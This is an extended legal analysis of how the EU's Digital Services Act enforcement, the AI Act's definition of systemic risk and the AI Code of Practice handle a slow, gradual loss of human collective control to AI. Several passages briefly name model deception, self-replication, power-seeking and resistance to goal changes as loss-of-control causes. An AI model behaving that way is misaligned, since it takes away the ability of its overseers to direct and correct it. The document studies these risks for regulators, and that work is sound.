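The decisions also count some effects that involve other companies. For example, Temu's affiliated influencers promote its products on social media that Temu does not run. Catalina Goanta, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed, says the Commission has for the first time acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34. In her view, a marketplace has to show that it understands the consequences of its business even when they occur on other systems. That makes it harder for a company to limit its assessment to its own website, but it still does not oblige anyone to add up the effects of all companies.

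Some of the faults in the two cases would be just as easy to prove for a harm that develops slowly, such as damage to civic discourse. The Commission could tell from the risk assessment if the company had copied general remarks about polarisation, ignored its recommender system or never compared its moderators' workload with the number of moderators.

The Commission has a harder case when a company writes a thorough assessment and concludes that the risk is low. It then needs independent evidence about the risk itself to show that the conclusion is wrong. Temu's underestimate came to light because somebody bought and tested the chargers. Without a comparable test, the Commission may be unable to prove that a careful assessment is mistaken, and the company can comply with the duty to assess despite the error.

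### Why illegal goods are easier

EU lawmakers have already limited how much of a chemical a toy may contain, and a laboratory can measure whether a toy exceeds the limit. The Commission therefore makes no political choice when it calls the toy dangerous, and the *Meroni* objection is weak. However, no law sets a minimum variety of views that a news feed must contain.

A single purchase is enough to show that a charger is unsafe, but showing that people are losing influence over their institutions requires measuring the same thing in the same way at least twice, probably years apart. The TikTok rabbit-hole case falls between these two, because officials could collect videos as testers collect toys, but they needed psychologists and psychiatrists to explain why the sequence of videos was harmful.

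The two fines over illegal goods show how much evidence the Commission has gathered even where the harm is relatively simple. They do not show that it would lose a case about public debate, because it may have finished the marketplace cases first as the easiest to prove. In the X case, the Commission stated that some breaches were "self-explanatory". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) suggests that the Commission may need further investigative tools for questions such as whether TikTok's feed is addictive.

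### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The Commission's most recent findings again concern something it can count, in this case scam advertisements. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of such advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of them generated billions of impressions (appearances on a screen) in the EU. Some use AI-generated content to make it look as if a public figure made money from an investment. Users who click usually reach a fraudulent website that may ask for their payment details.

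Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It said that over the past year it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. It also said that it had removed 92% of those ads before any user reported them, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Meta does not do enough to protect users from fraudulent ads*. Like a marketplace's removal rate, these figures cover only what Meta removed and do not measure how much it missed. BEUC's members found that Meta had rejected nearly 43% of reports of illegal ads.

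One part of the Meta case is more useful for slow harms. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission pointed to evidence that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission used the yearly reports as a record over time, as lawmakers hoped when they wrote that assessments should build on each other. It could do the same for civic discourse if companies described that risk consistently from year to year, but several American companies changed their wording in 2025, which makes such a comparison much less reliable.

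The Commission also suggested measures that reach beyond Meta. According to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată cu titlu preliminar că Meta a încălcat Actul privind*, these include sharing warning signs of suspected scams with banks and other trusted third parties. This is practical because a bank may notice the payment and Meta the advertisement. But the suggestions are addressed only to Meta, and a fraudster it blocks can advertise elsewhere. Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, called scams a problem across several large platforms.

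### Researchers' access to data

Showing a gradual change takes years of data, unlike counting scams, and platforms hold most of that data. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain some of it. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, may use data that is already public on the platform. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* gives the number of likes, comments or reposts as examples. Researchers vetted by a national regulator may also request data that the public cannot see. In both cases, the research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU.

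The X decision shows how a platform can make the right to public data nearly worthless. The Commission did not publish the 183-page decision, but the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. Fabbri sets out its findings on researchers:

- Between August and November 2023, X had no dedicated procedure for them. They could pay up to $5,000 for a commercial API (an interface through which a program requests data), or write to an unpublicised email address that X never used to approve a request.
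- The free version of the API supplied at most 1,500 posts a month, too few for research.
- X approved no application before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them.
- X turned down some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it.
- X's terms banned scraping, the automatic copying of data from web pages, which the Commission considered necessary for studying the recommender system.

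Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what X had offered academics when it was called Twitter. Even with a generous allowance, the time limit would have made slow changes awkward to study, because six months covers only a fraction of them.

X rejected some applications for data on the ground that the research did not concern systemic risks, although the Commission thought it did. How broadly a company reads "systemic risk" therefore affects who receives data. A researcher studying a gradual loss of human control might need the data to show that the risk is real, but be refused because nobody has yet established that it is a systemic risk. The Commission would greatly help such research by making clear that applicants need only a plausible link to Article 34.

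X's advertising archive, which Article 39 requires, was also incomplete. A French research institute found that it contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users between 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's own research supported this. When an advertiser deleted a post, the post's content disappeared from the archive, although X had to keep it for a year. Someone comparing political advertising from one year to the next could mistake such gaps for a trend.

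In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under the plan, X will screen researchers' applications for data faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge and stop forbidding them to scrape it. It will also improve its advertising archive. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of weak audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so the results cannot be properly checked until 2027.

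In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok, like X, had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Four platforms had by then received such findings, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* reports the Commission's initial view that burdensome procedures at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The Commission's investigation of Temu over researchers' access was still open in May 2026.

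On this record, access to public data worked poorly for the first two years, and the improvements promised in 2026 are unproven. Better access would still leave a gap, because public data shows what people posted and how many liked it, but not what appeared in each user's feed. Studying whether feeds have narrowed requires records of what users saw, so the vetted route matters more for slow harm. Researchers also need those records to go back far enough, and a right of access granted in 2027 will not help if the platform has already deleted them.

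## How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The Commission's cases under the DSA all start from Article 34's list of systemic risks, which applies to a designated service however advanced its technology is. The AI Act instead defines systemic risk, and under Article 3(65) a risk qualifies only if it is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The rest of the definition is open-ended, but this condition is the main reason a gradual loss of human control may fall outside the law. Whether it does depends largely on whether people come to rely on AI because of what the most advanced models can do or because AI of ordinary quality is everywhere.

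### The parts of the definition

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the definition as one long clause. It has four parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact comes either from the models' reach or from harm, already visible or reasonably foreseeable, to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to "the society as a whole".
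- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model through the firms that build products on it to the people who use them.

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the copy of the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* was unchanged that September.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This suits an event such as an explosion, which either happens or does not. A gradual loss has no single moment when it happens, so a company would first have to choose a degree of loss and then estimate the probability of reaching it. It might ask how likely it is that, ten years from now, most councillors in the EU will be unable to explain their own decisions. The definition allows this but does not set the period that the estimate must cover. If the chance that such a loss sets in is 2% in any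 one year, it is about 18% over ten years, and a company that looks only one year ahead will report 2%.

### Market, society and value chain

The reference to the Union market looks like a serious obstacle. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out two readings of it. On the narrow reading, only economic interests count. The Act's legal basis gives this some support, because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to harmonise the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which the market includes the legal rules that hold it together, among them fundamental rights. They concede that the wording does not settle the matter, since it still requires proof of an effect on the market as well as on rights. The DSA has the same legal basis but no such condition.

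In practice the market condition may exclude less than they fear. Under the definition, reach alone can account for the market impact, and a model that millions of people use at work has wide reach. Some of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is also plainly economic. If AI systems replace most paid work, the labour market changes beyond recognition, an effect that Article 34 of the DSA does not obviously cover. Purely political losses are the hardest to fit under the market condition, because a council that stops reading objections, for example, still buys and sells as it did before.

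The AI Act protects a broad range of interests. Article 1(1), in AGORA's copy, counts democracy and the rule of law among the fundamental rights that the Act protects, so a developer can't easily argue that democratic institutions are not its concern. The phrase "the society as a whole" is broader still. As under the DSA, foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, and each published account of how people might gradually lose control makes it harder to argue that the risk is unforeseeable.

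The value-chain condition helps with harm that has many contributors. Suppose the residents' writing assistant, the planning office's sorting tool and the councillors' legal assistant are separate products that all run on one developer's model. The DSA would treat them as unrelated services, if it covered them at all. Under the AI Act, that developer has to consider the risks from the use of its model, which includes looking at all three products together. Hacker and colleagues call the spread of risk from a model into the applications built on it "vertical" diffusion, whereas a platform's risks spread horizontally among users.

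The addition covers only the developer's own customers. If the three products run on three rival models, each developer again sees only a small part. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures that several models share from risks that come from one widely used model and from risks that arise when institutions such as police forces or banks build AI into their decisions. The council example has elements of all three, but a definition that starts from a model's capabilities deals best with risks from one model.

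### Specific to high-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced general-purpose models, but it is unclear what makes a risk "specific" to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The strictest requires that the kind of risk first appear with the most advanced models. That would exclude nearly everything, including cyberattacks, which older models can already assist. The loosest requires only that the most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if ordinary models have it too, such as the ability to write text. On the middle reading, a risk could be specific if its level is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others.

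Some commentators would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the comparison of capability levels prevails. Article 3(2) treats risk as a matter of degree, and under recital 110 systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Article 51 also measures capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if writing fluent text were enough to qualify. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, are if anything stricter, because they call systemic risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models" themselves.

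This definition makes it difficult for the law to cover slow erosion. Sorting and summarising five hundred letters does not take a frontier model. If the planning office could do it just as well with a cheap two-year-old model, the council would drift in the same direction without the most advanced models. A risk that is about equally high with ordinary and advanced models is not systemic under the Act, however high it is.

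Neither the definition nor recital 110 explains how the Commission should compare the levels of risk, and the method can change the result. In an invented example with two equally severe harms, the chance of widespread dependence on AI within ten years is 30% with ordinary models and 33% with the most advanced ones. The chance that somebody builds a biological weapon with a model's help is 0.1% with ordinary models and 1% with the most advanced. The weapon risk has grown tenfold and the dependence risk by a tenth, so a regulator who compares ratios would call only the weapon risk specific to the most advanced models. But those models add 3 percentage points to the chance of dependence and only 0.9 to the chance of a weapon, so a regulator who compares the added harm would put dependence first.

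The test that Hacker and colleagues apply to three other harms suggests a better argument for counting reliance as a systemic risk. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, though the studies they cite disagree about whether bias grows with model size. They also count environmental damage, because the largest models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. They largely exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, because better models produce fewer of them. One study they cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. They see only a "narrow road" to including hallucinations, which is that an advanced model may word its errors more convincingly.

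Unlike hallucinations, which become rarer as models improve, reliance probably increases, because people check a tool less as it gets better. Suppose a councillor's assistant gets 20 summaries in every 100 wrong. She reads half of the original letters to be safe, and ten errors slip past her. With a better assistant that gets two wrong, she stops reading the letters, and only two errors slip past. Her decisions have improved, but she now depends entirely on the tool. The progress that keeps hallucinations out of the definition could therefore bring dependence within it, at least for tasks that people would never have given to a weaker model. Judging which objections have legal weight is more likely to be such a task than sorting the post. Developers could test this idea by comparing how often users of older and newer models check the output. Without such data, it is only a plausible argument.

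The most advanced models usually keep that position for months, though, while an erosion of control may take ten years. If a ministry stops drafting its own laws because of a leading model, that model will be ordinary by the time the consequences appear. Hacker and colleagues use the term "moving target problem" for cases where a model drops out of the top group because others have overtaken it, even though its risks and users are the same.

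### Which models fall under the duties

The definition sets out which risks count, and Articles 51 and 52 determine which developers must address them. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

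When a provider argues that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the Commission decides whether the arguments are well enough supported (EY, 2025). Hacker and colleagues claim that high capabilities alone are never enough for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk, since a model with near-perfect safeguards might be very advanced yet harmless. This fits Article 52 but is hard to reconcile with Article 51, under which meeting "any" of the conditions is enough. In practice, the difference is mostly about who has to raise the question of risk. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models classified this way, according to the text on law firm Hannes Snellman's website.

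To decide whether a model has an equivalent impact, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with technical criteria: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the data, the computation and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include the model's autonomy and its reach, and Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) gives 10,000 registered business users as a benchmark for reach. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

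This route is the chapter's most promising way to cover slow harm, since a model of middling ability could qualify because half the offices in Europe use it. But once the Commission designates that model, its provider has to assess systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities that the model may not have. Read strictly, the definition would leave the provider with duties but no risks to apply them to. The sensible solution is to read "specific" more loosely for models that qualify by impact, but a company would probably contest that.

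A model trained above the computing threshold normally stays in the category when better models appear, so a fixed threshold reduces the moving-target problem, and raising it would make it worse. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". An internal note, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), put that review among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on systemic-risk criteria. If those are the criteria in Annex XIII, the Commission has postponed work on the part of the definition that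 could take account of widespread ordinary use.

### What providers must do

Testing and risk assessment are the duties in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* that matter most for slow harm. The tests must follow standardised, up-to-date protocols, and the assessment must cover possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rest of the article, which lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical specification).

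Evaluation would probably find nothing wrong with the assistants in the council example, because they summarise accurately and refuse improper requests. Only the general duty to assess risks from a model's use covers harm from a model that works properly, and Article 55 gives no method for that assessment. A provider that took this duty seriously would have to find out what its business customers had stopped doing themselves, which a laboratory test can't show.

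The words "at Union level" set a minimum scale, much as the Amazon judgment did for platforms. An effect on one town council would be too small, but a similar shift across a thousand councils, caused by their use of products built on the same model, could plausibly qualify.

### Recital 110: an open list or a catalogue of events

Recital 110 of the AI Act is the lawmakers' fullest account of what they meant by systemic risk, and both sides of the argument can cite it.

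The recital opens with examples of systemic risks, which "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. It adds negative effects on "democratic processes" and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It does not mention elections, and a council's planning procedure is also a democratic process. Under the recital, risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and can arise at any point in its life. The recital then gives a longer list of risks that international approaches have identified "so far", which implies that lawmakers expected others. Some of these, such as bias that harms "communities or societies" and disinformation that threatens democratic values, can build up without any single incident, so on this reading the list also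 covers slow harm.

A developer's lawyer could argue the opposite, that a decline with no trigger is not the kind of risk lawmakers meant. Most of the recital describes harms that happen on a particular day, such as those from accidents, weapons, cyberattacks and interference with infrastructure. It ends with the risk that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community, which is close to the idea of contagion in finance.

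The text better supports the open reading. The chain reaction is one of several listed items, and the others don't depend on it. Article 3(65) would have been the natural place to require an event, but it contains no such requirement. If the list covered only events, there would also be no reason for it to include discriminatory content.

The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which concerns models that do something other than what people wanted. This phrase is of limited help with the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence even though each model may do precisely what its operator asked. The reference to democratic processes is a better basis for covering that scenario.

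On either reading, a recital cannot widen an article, so an effect on democratic processes must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as a systemic risk. Recital 110 does offer one argument for applying that requirement less strictly, because it lists false and discriminatory content among the systemic risks even though ordinary models also produce it.

### Accumulated harm and serious incidents

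Lawmakers expressly mentioned slow harm elsewhere in the Act. *Recital 29* explains why the Act prohibits certain AI systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The significant harm that justifies a ban includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", whether or not the provider intended the harm.

The recital concerns the prohibitions in Article 5, not the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, these prohibitions aim to ensure that individuals can still make autonomous decisions. A councillor who freely chooses a time-saving tool is not being manipulated. The recital also covers harm to persons and groups of persons but does not mention institutions.

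It could still influence how courts interpret systemic risk, in either direction. A developer would point out that lawmakers used "accumulated over time" in recital 29 but left it out of recital 110. The Commission could reply that Article 3(2) defines risk for the whole Act in terms of "harm", and that recital 29 shows harm in this Act can accumulate. The Commission's reply is more convincing, because an omission from an expressly incomplete list proves very little.

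The reporting duty, by contrast, applies only when something goes wrong. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident may lead to the listed harms "directly or indirectly", which allows a loose causal link, but there must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". In the council example nothing goes wrong, so the developer never has to file a report. The Commission learns about acute harm from incident reports as it happens, but would learn about slow harm only if a developer chose to look for it in a risk assessment.

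### Whether the DSA identifies systemic risk better

Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA has no market condition, and a platform keeps its duties even if a rival has built something more sophisticated. The AI Act, they write, wrongly implies that only the most advanced models can endanger society. Their counterexamples include image generators that are far less advanced than the leading models but produce fake nude pictures of real people. They would delete the market condition and separate two questions that Article 3(65) combines: what a systemic risk is, and which developers must deal with it. Lawmakers could still use thresholds to exempt small firms without making those thresholds part of the definition of risk.

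This criticism of the drafting is convincing. The best reply is that the AI Act covers companies the DSA does not. The DSA's broad list applies only to designated platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover an office assistant inside a ministry, where much of a gradual handover of decisions would take place. The AI Act applies to the developer of the model behind that assistant, so its definition may be more useful than the DSA's list, despite its flaws.

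The specificity condition is useful because it covers only the difference that the most advanced models make, for which a developer can reasonably be held responsible. If the council would drift just as far with any of twenty older models, an order against one developer would only lead the planning office to switch to another. Lawmakers have other tools for harm from ordinary models. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, whatever the model's capabilities, which deals with the counterexample directly. A similar ban would not work for slow erosion, because no particular output of the council's assistants is objectionable enough to prohibit.

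### Whether the category only institutionalises uncertainty

Carey argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their ignorance about what general-purpose models might do, and so made that ignorance a permanent part of the law. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, since it compares models with whichever models are currently best. Thresholds are backward-looking, because regulators set them from the performance of past models. He draws a parallel with EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which aimed to let small fish escape. Scientists later found that removing the biggest fish left a poorer breeding stock. A scientific view written into law can stay in force after scientists have dropped it.

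Carey also argues that, because the Act leaves the content of systemic risk open, developers help to define it through their own assessments and the Code of Practice, and that they tend to choose risks they can measure and model. He adds that the Act attaches the systemic-risk duties to models, although the harm arises in the products built on them. The maker of a product that runs on a systemic-risk model has little more than transparency duties unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. He sees no easy remedy, since heavier duties on product makers would burden small firms.

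He overstates one point when he writes that the computing threshold assumes that smaller models lack the potential for systemic risk. As he describes himself, Article 51 allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold. More importantly, the uncertainty existed before the law. If lawmakers had written a closed list in 2024, they would have filled it with harms that people could already measure, and left out a slow loss of human control. The vague wording leaves room for it. The Commission has also tried to reduce the uncertainty. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six reports on how to categorise general-purpose models and when they might pose systemic risks.

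That reply fits the text of the law better than its use in practice. An open category helps with slow harm only if someone insists on including it. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers only since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), and it does not appear to have published a decision that interprets Article 3(65). In the meantime, developers write the assessments, and those with limited budgets will start with the risks they have tests for.

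## Which risks the Code of Practice tells AI developers to assess

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but sets out no method, so much depends on the Code of Practice. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory must assess. Gradual loss of human control over institutions is not one of them. Signatories must also search for further risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes. Slow harms can therefore enter a developer's assessment, but the developer decides whether to keep them in it.

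Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, but then they must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either, according to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The choice of risks may still matter beyond the signatories, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may influence what other countries expect of AI developers.

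### From a list of risks to a decision on release

A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document that describes how it assesses risks and how much risk it accepts. Before releasing a model, it then works through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
2. It writes scenarios that describe how each harm might come about.
3. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, modelling the scenarios and estimating the probability and severity of the harm.
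4. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and repeats the assessment. It may go ahead only once the risks are acceptable.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains its reasoning, normally by the day of release.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer must keep monitoring the model after release and update the Model Report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. One example of grounds for an update is a material change in how people use the model. If people gradually hand over decisions to the model, that could be such a change, but the developer would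 have to notice it.

### The four specified risks

The Code's first specified risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents. A developer must assess, for instance, whether its model makes it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons. It must also assess whether the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier. An attacker may prepare for years, but investigators can date the event that causes the harm.

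Harmful manipulation is closer to slow harm, since beliefs can shift over months. Samwald and colleagues define it as enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, whether in a large population or in a few people who make important decisions. They add that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes. The word "strategic" narrows the risk considerably, because it implies that somebody, or perhaps the model itself, has an aim.

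In the town council example, the tool that summarises objections might regularly shorten the emotional letters and keep the technical ones. After some years the councillors would have a distorted idea of what residents care about, though nobody had targeted them and even the tool's maker might not have known. If a property developer had paid for the same distortion, it would easily fit the definition. The damage to self-government would be the same in both cases, so the definition separates them by intention.

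### Control of a model and collective control

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A society could keep that ability for every model it uses and still be unable to govern itself without them, because its officials no longer know how to draft a law or check a budget. That harm falls outside the definition.

The Code could be read more generously to cover dependence on models, but that would put two quite different problems under one name. In favour of this reading, if a ministry could switch off its models only by ceasing to function, one might reasonably doubt that it still has the ability to switch them off. Under its recitals, the Code should also be interpreted purposively, with a focus on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But nearly all the causes that Samwald and colleagues list, such as deception, self-replication,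 power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals, concern how a model behaves, while dependence concerns what people and institutions have stopped doing. Under the generous reading, developers would probably go on testing only for the model's behaviour.

A developer that solved the problem of loss of control in the Code's sense could speed up the decline in collective control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They point out that a government depends partly on officials who might refuse an order. If a minister replaces those officials with a model that obeys him perfectly, the developer has passed the Code's test for loss of control, but citizens have lost one of their protections. Reliability has a similar effect at a smaller scale, because offices hand more work to tools that do as they ask.

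A good result on loss of control in the Code's sense is therefore no evidence about the slower risk of society losing collective control. That is no reason to want less controllable models, because a society whose models ignored instructions would also lose collective control, and much faster.

### The open search for other risks

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to list the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. The signatory must start from the kinds of harm named in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, from public health to society as a whole. The Code also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including economic security, public mental health, freedom of expression, democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

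This part of the Code is its best means of covering harm that builds up slowly. Unlike the AI Act's recital 110, it mentions concentration of power, and it requires signatories to search for risks. It also lists the number of people who use a model, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the social environment as possible sources of risk. A conscientious developer could put together most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument from these entries.

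Concentration of power differs from gradual loss of control because some group gains power at the expense of others, as when one company comes to supply every ministry in a country. In the council example, nobody gains much. The councillors have lost their grasp of the decisions, but neither the residents nor the toolmaker has gained it. That case fits better under democratic processes, though risks to society as a whole would also cover it.

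Developers must analyse the four specified risks, but the Code's weakness is that they can drop any other risk after considering it. For example, a developer can list "democratic processes", conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and analyse it no further. The developer must describe its identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office can see the reasoning and challenge it. The public may not be able to, because companies publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

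The precautionary principle in the Code's recitals gives the AI Office some support for such a challenge, because signatories recognise there that they should extrapolate "current adoption rates" when they identify systemic risks. If 5% of European councils used AI summaries of objections and the share doubled every year, it would reach 80% after four years. A developer that extrapolates would at least have to consider what happens when most councils work this way.

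### Essential and contributing characteristics

Under the Code, signatories consider two groups of characteristics when deciding whether a risk is systemic. The three essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) on high-impact capabilities, the EU market and the value chain. The six contributing characteristics are features that systemic risks often have.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning in the Code | Fit with a gradual loss of collective control |
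|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with capabilities or appears at the frontier | Arguable, since people check better tools less |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Good |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise rapidly, perhaps faster than mitigations | Poor |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Good, since changes in the economy affect states and culture |
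| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Undoing the change takes extraordinary effort, resources or time | Good |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Poor, since many small contributions add up |

High velocity and asymmetric impact are characteristics that fit an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack. A ten-year decline in institutions fits the characteristics of irreversibility and compounding effects at least as well, because institutions lose skills gradually and can take a generation to rebuild them.

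The contributing characteristics have little legal weight. They inform a signatory's judgment, but the Code doesn't require a risk to have a minimum number of them. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk merely because it develops slowly, and a risk with all six is still not systemic if it fails one of the three essential tests. In cases of doubt, signatories must interpret the whole appendix in light of the Act's definitions. So the main obstacle to classifying a risk as systemic remains the condition that it be "specific" to the most advanced models, which the Code does not relax.

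### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: versions of the final four, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. In the final text, models that create or improve other models appear as a possible cause of loss of control, and non-discrimination appears only as an example in the open search. Discrimination is typically a cumulative harm, which can consist of thousands of refused loans or job applications that each look unremarkable. The risks that remain on the compulsory list mostly end in a specific event or involve someone's deliberate strategy.

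There is a reasonable case for the shorter list. Developers have more experience testing for cyber and biological risks, and other EU laws already prohibit discrimination. A long compulsory list might also have led developers to write vague paragraphs like those Liberties and EPD found in the platforms' risk reports.

The drafters also dropped numerical targets and put more emphasis on reporting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of how well a company keeps its commitments, and according to its introduction, none were expected in the final version. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. According to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final text has less detail on what a company's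 framework should contain and relies more on general principles.

Indicators would probably have covered only what developers already measured, so their absence does not disadvantage anyone who wants to add a new risk. But without them, the AI Office has no common figure to compare from year to year, which makes slow harm hard to detect.

### Why tests before release favour fast harms

A developer has to decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. At that point it can measure the model's capabilities, for example by testing how often the model can break into a protected computer system. But it can't yet observe the long-term effects of the model's use, such as what many councils will have stopped doing for themselves five years later.

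The Code's acceptance criteria also focus on model capabilities. For each identified risk, a signatory normally defines tiers of increasing danger. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable, to be defined by model capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a company might place the next tier at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. No comparable tier exists for dependence, because whether an assistant leaves a planning office competent or helpless can vary with how careful the office is.

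If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the Code of Practice lets a signatory use other appropriate criteria, except for the four specified risks. Estimates of risk may also be in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can't drop a risk simply because it has no percentage for it. These provisions allow the Code to cover slow harms, but they also leave the AI Office with much less to enforce. For example, a developer could commit to monitoring the effects on democratic processes and acting if they become serious, and it might never have to act.

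A developer could run a better test by giving 300 planning officials an assistant for six months, taking it away, and checking how many could still explain and defend their decisions. The Code would permit such a study, since evaluations under it can cover a model's effects on people as well as its capabilities. But it suggests that 20 business days is long enough to evaluate most risks, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. A six-month study would delay release by most of that time, unless the developer ran it on an earlier model and assumed that the results carried over.

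The rules for less capable models create another gap. A signatory has lighter duties for a model that scores no higher on benchmarks than one it has already assessed and accepted. A slightly weaker model that costs a tenth as much might be used in ten times as many offices and contribute more to dependence. The lighter duties no longer apply if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, but the differences it must look for are mainly technical, such as architecture and capabilities.

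The safeguards that Samwald and colleagues list are also suited to preventing misuse. They include filtering training data, blocking harmful requests and limiting access to vetted users. A councillor's request for a summary is harmless, so a filter would let it through. Of the listed measures, only expanding access gradually could slow a handover of decisions, and it would clearly disadvantage the developer.

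### What developers' own frameworks cover

Several developers published their own safety frameworks before or alongside the Code. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI adds a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

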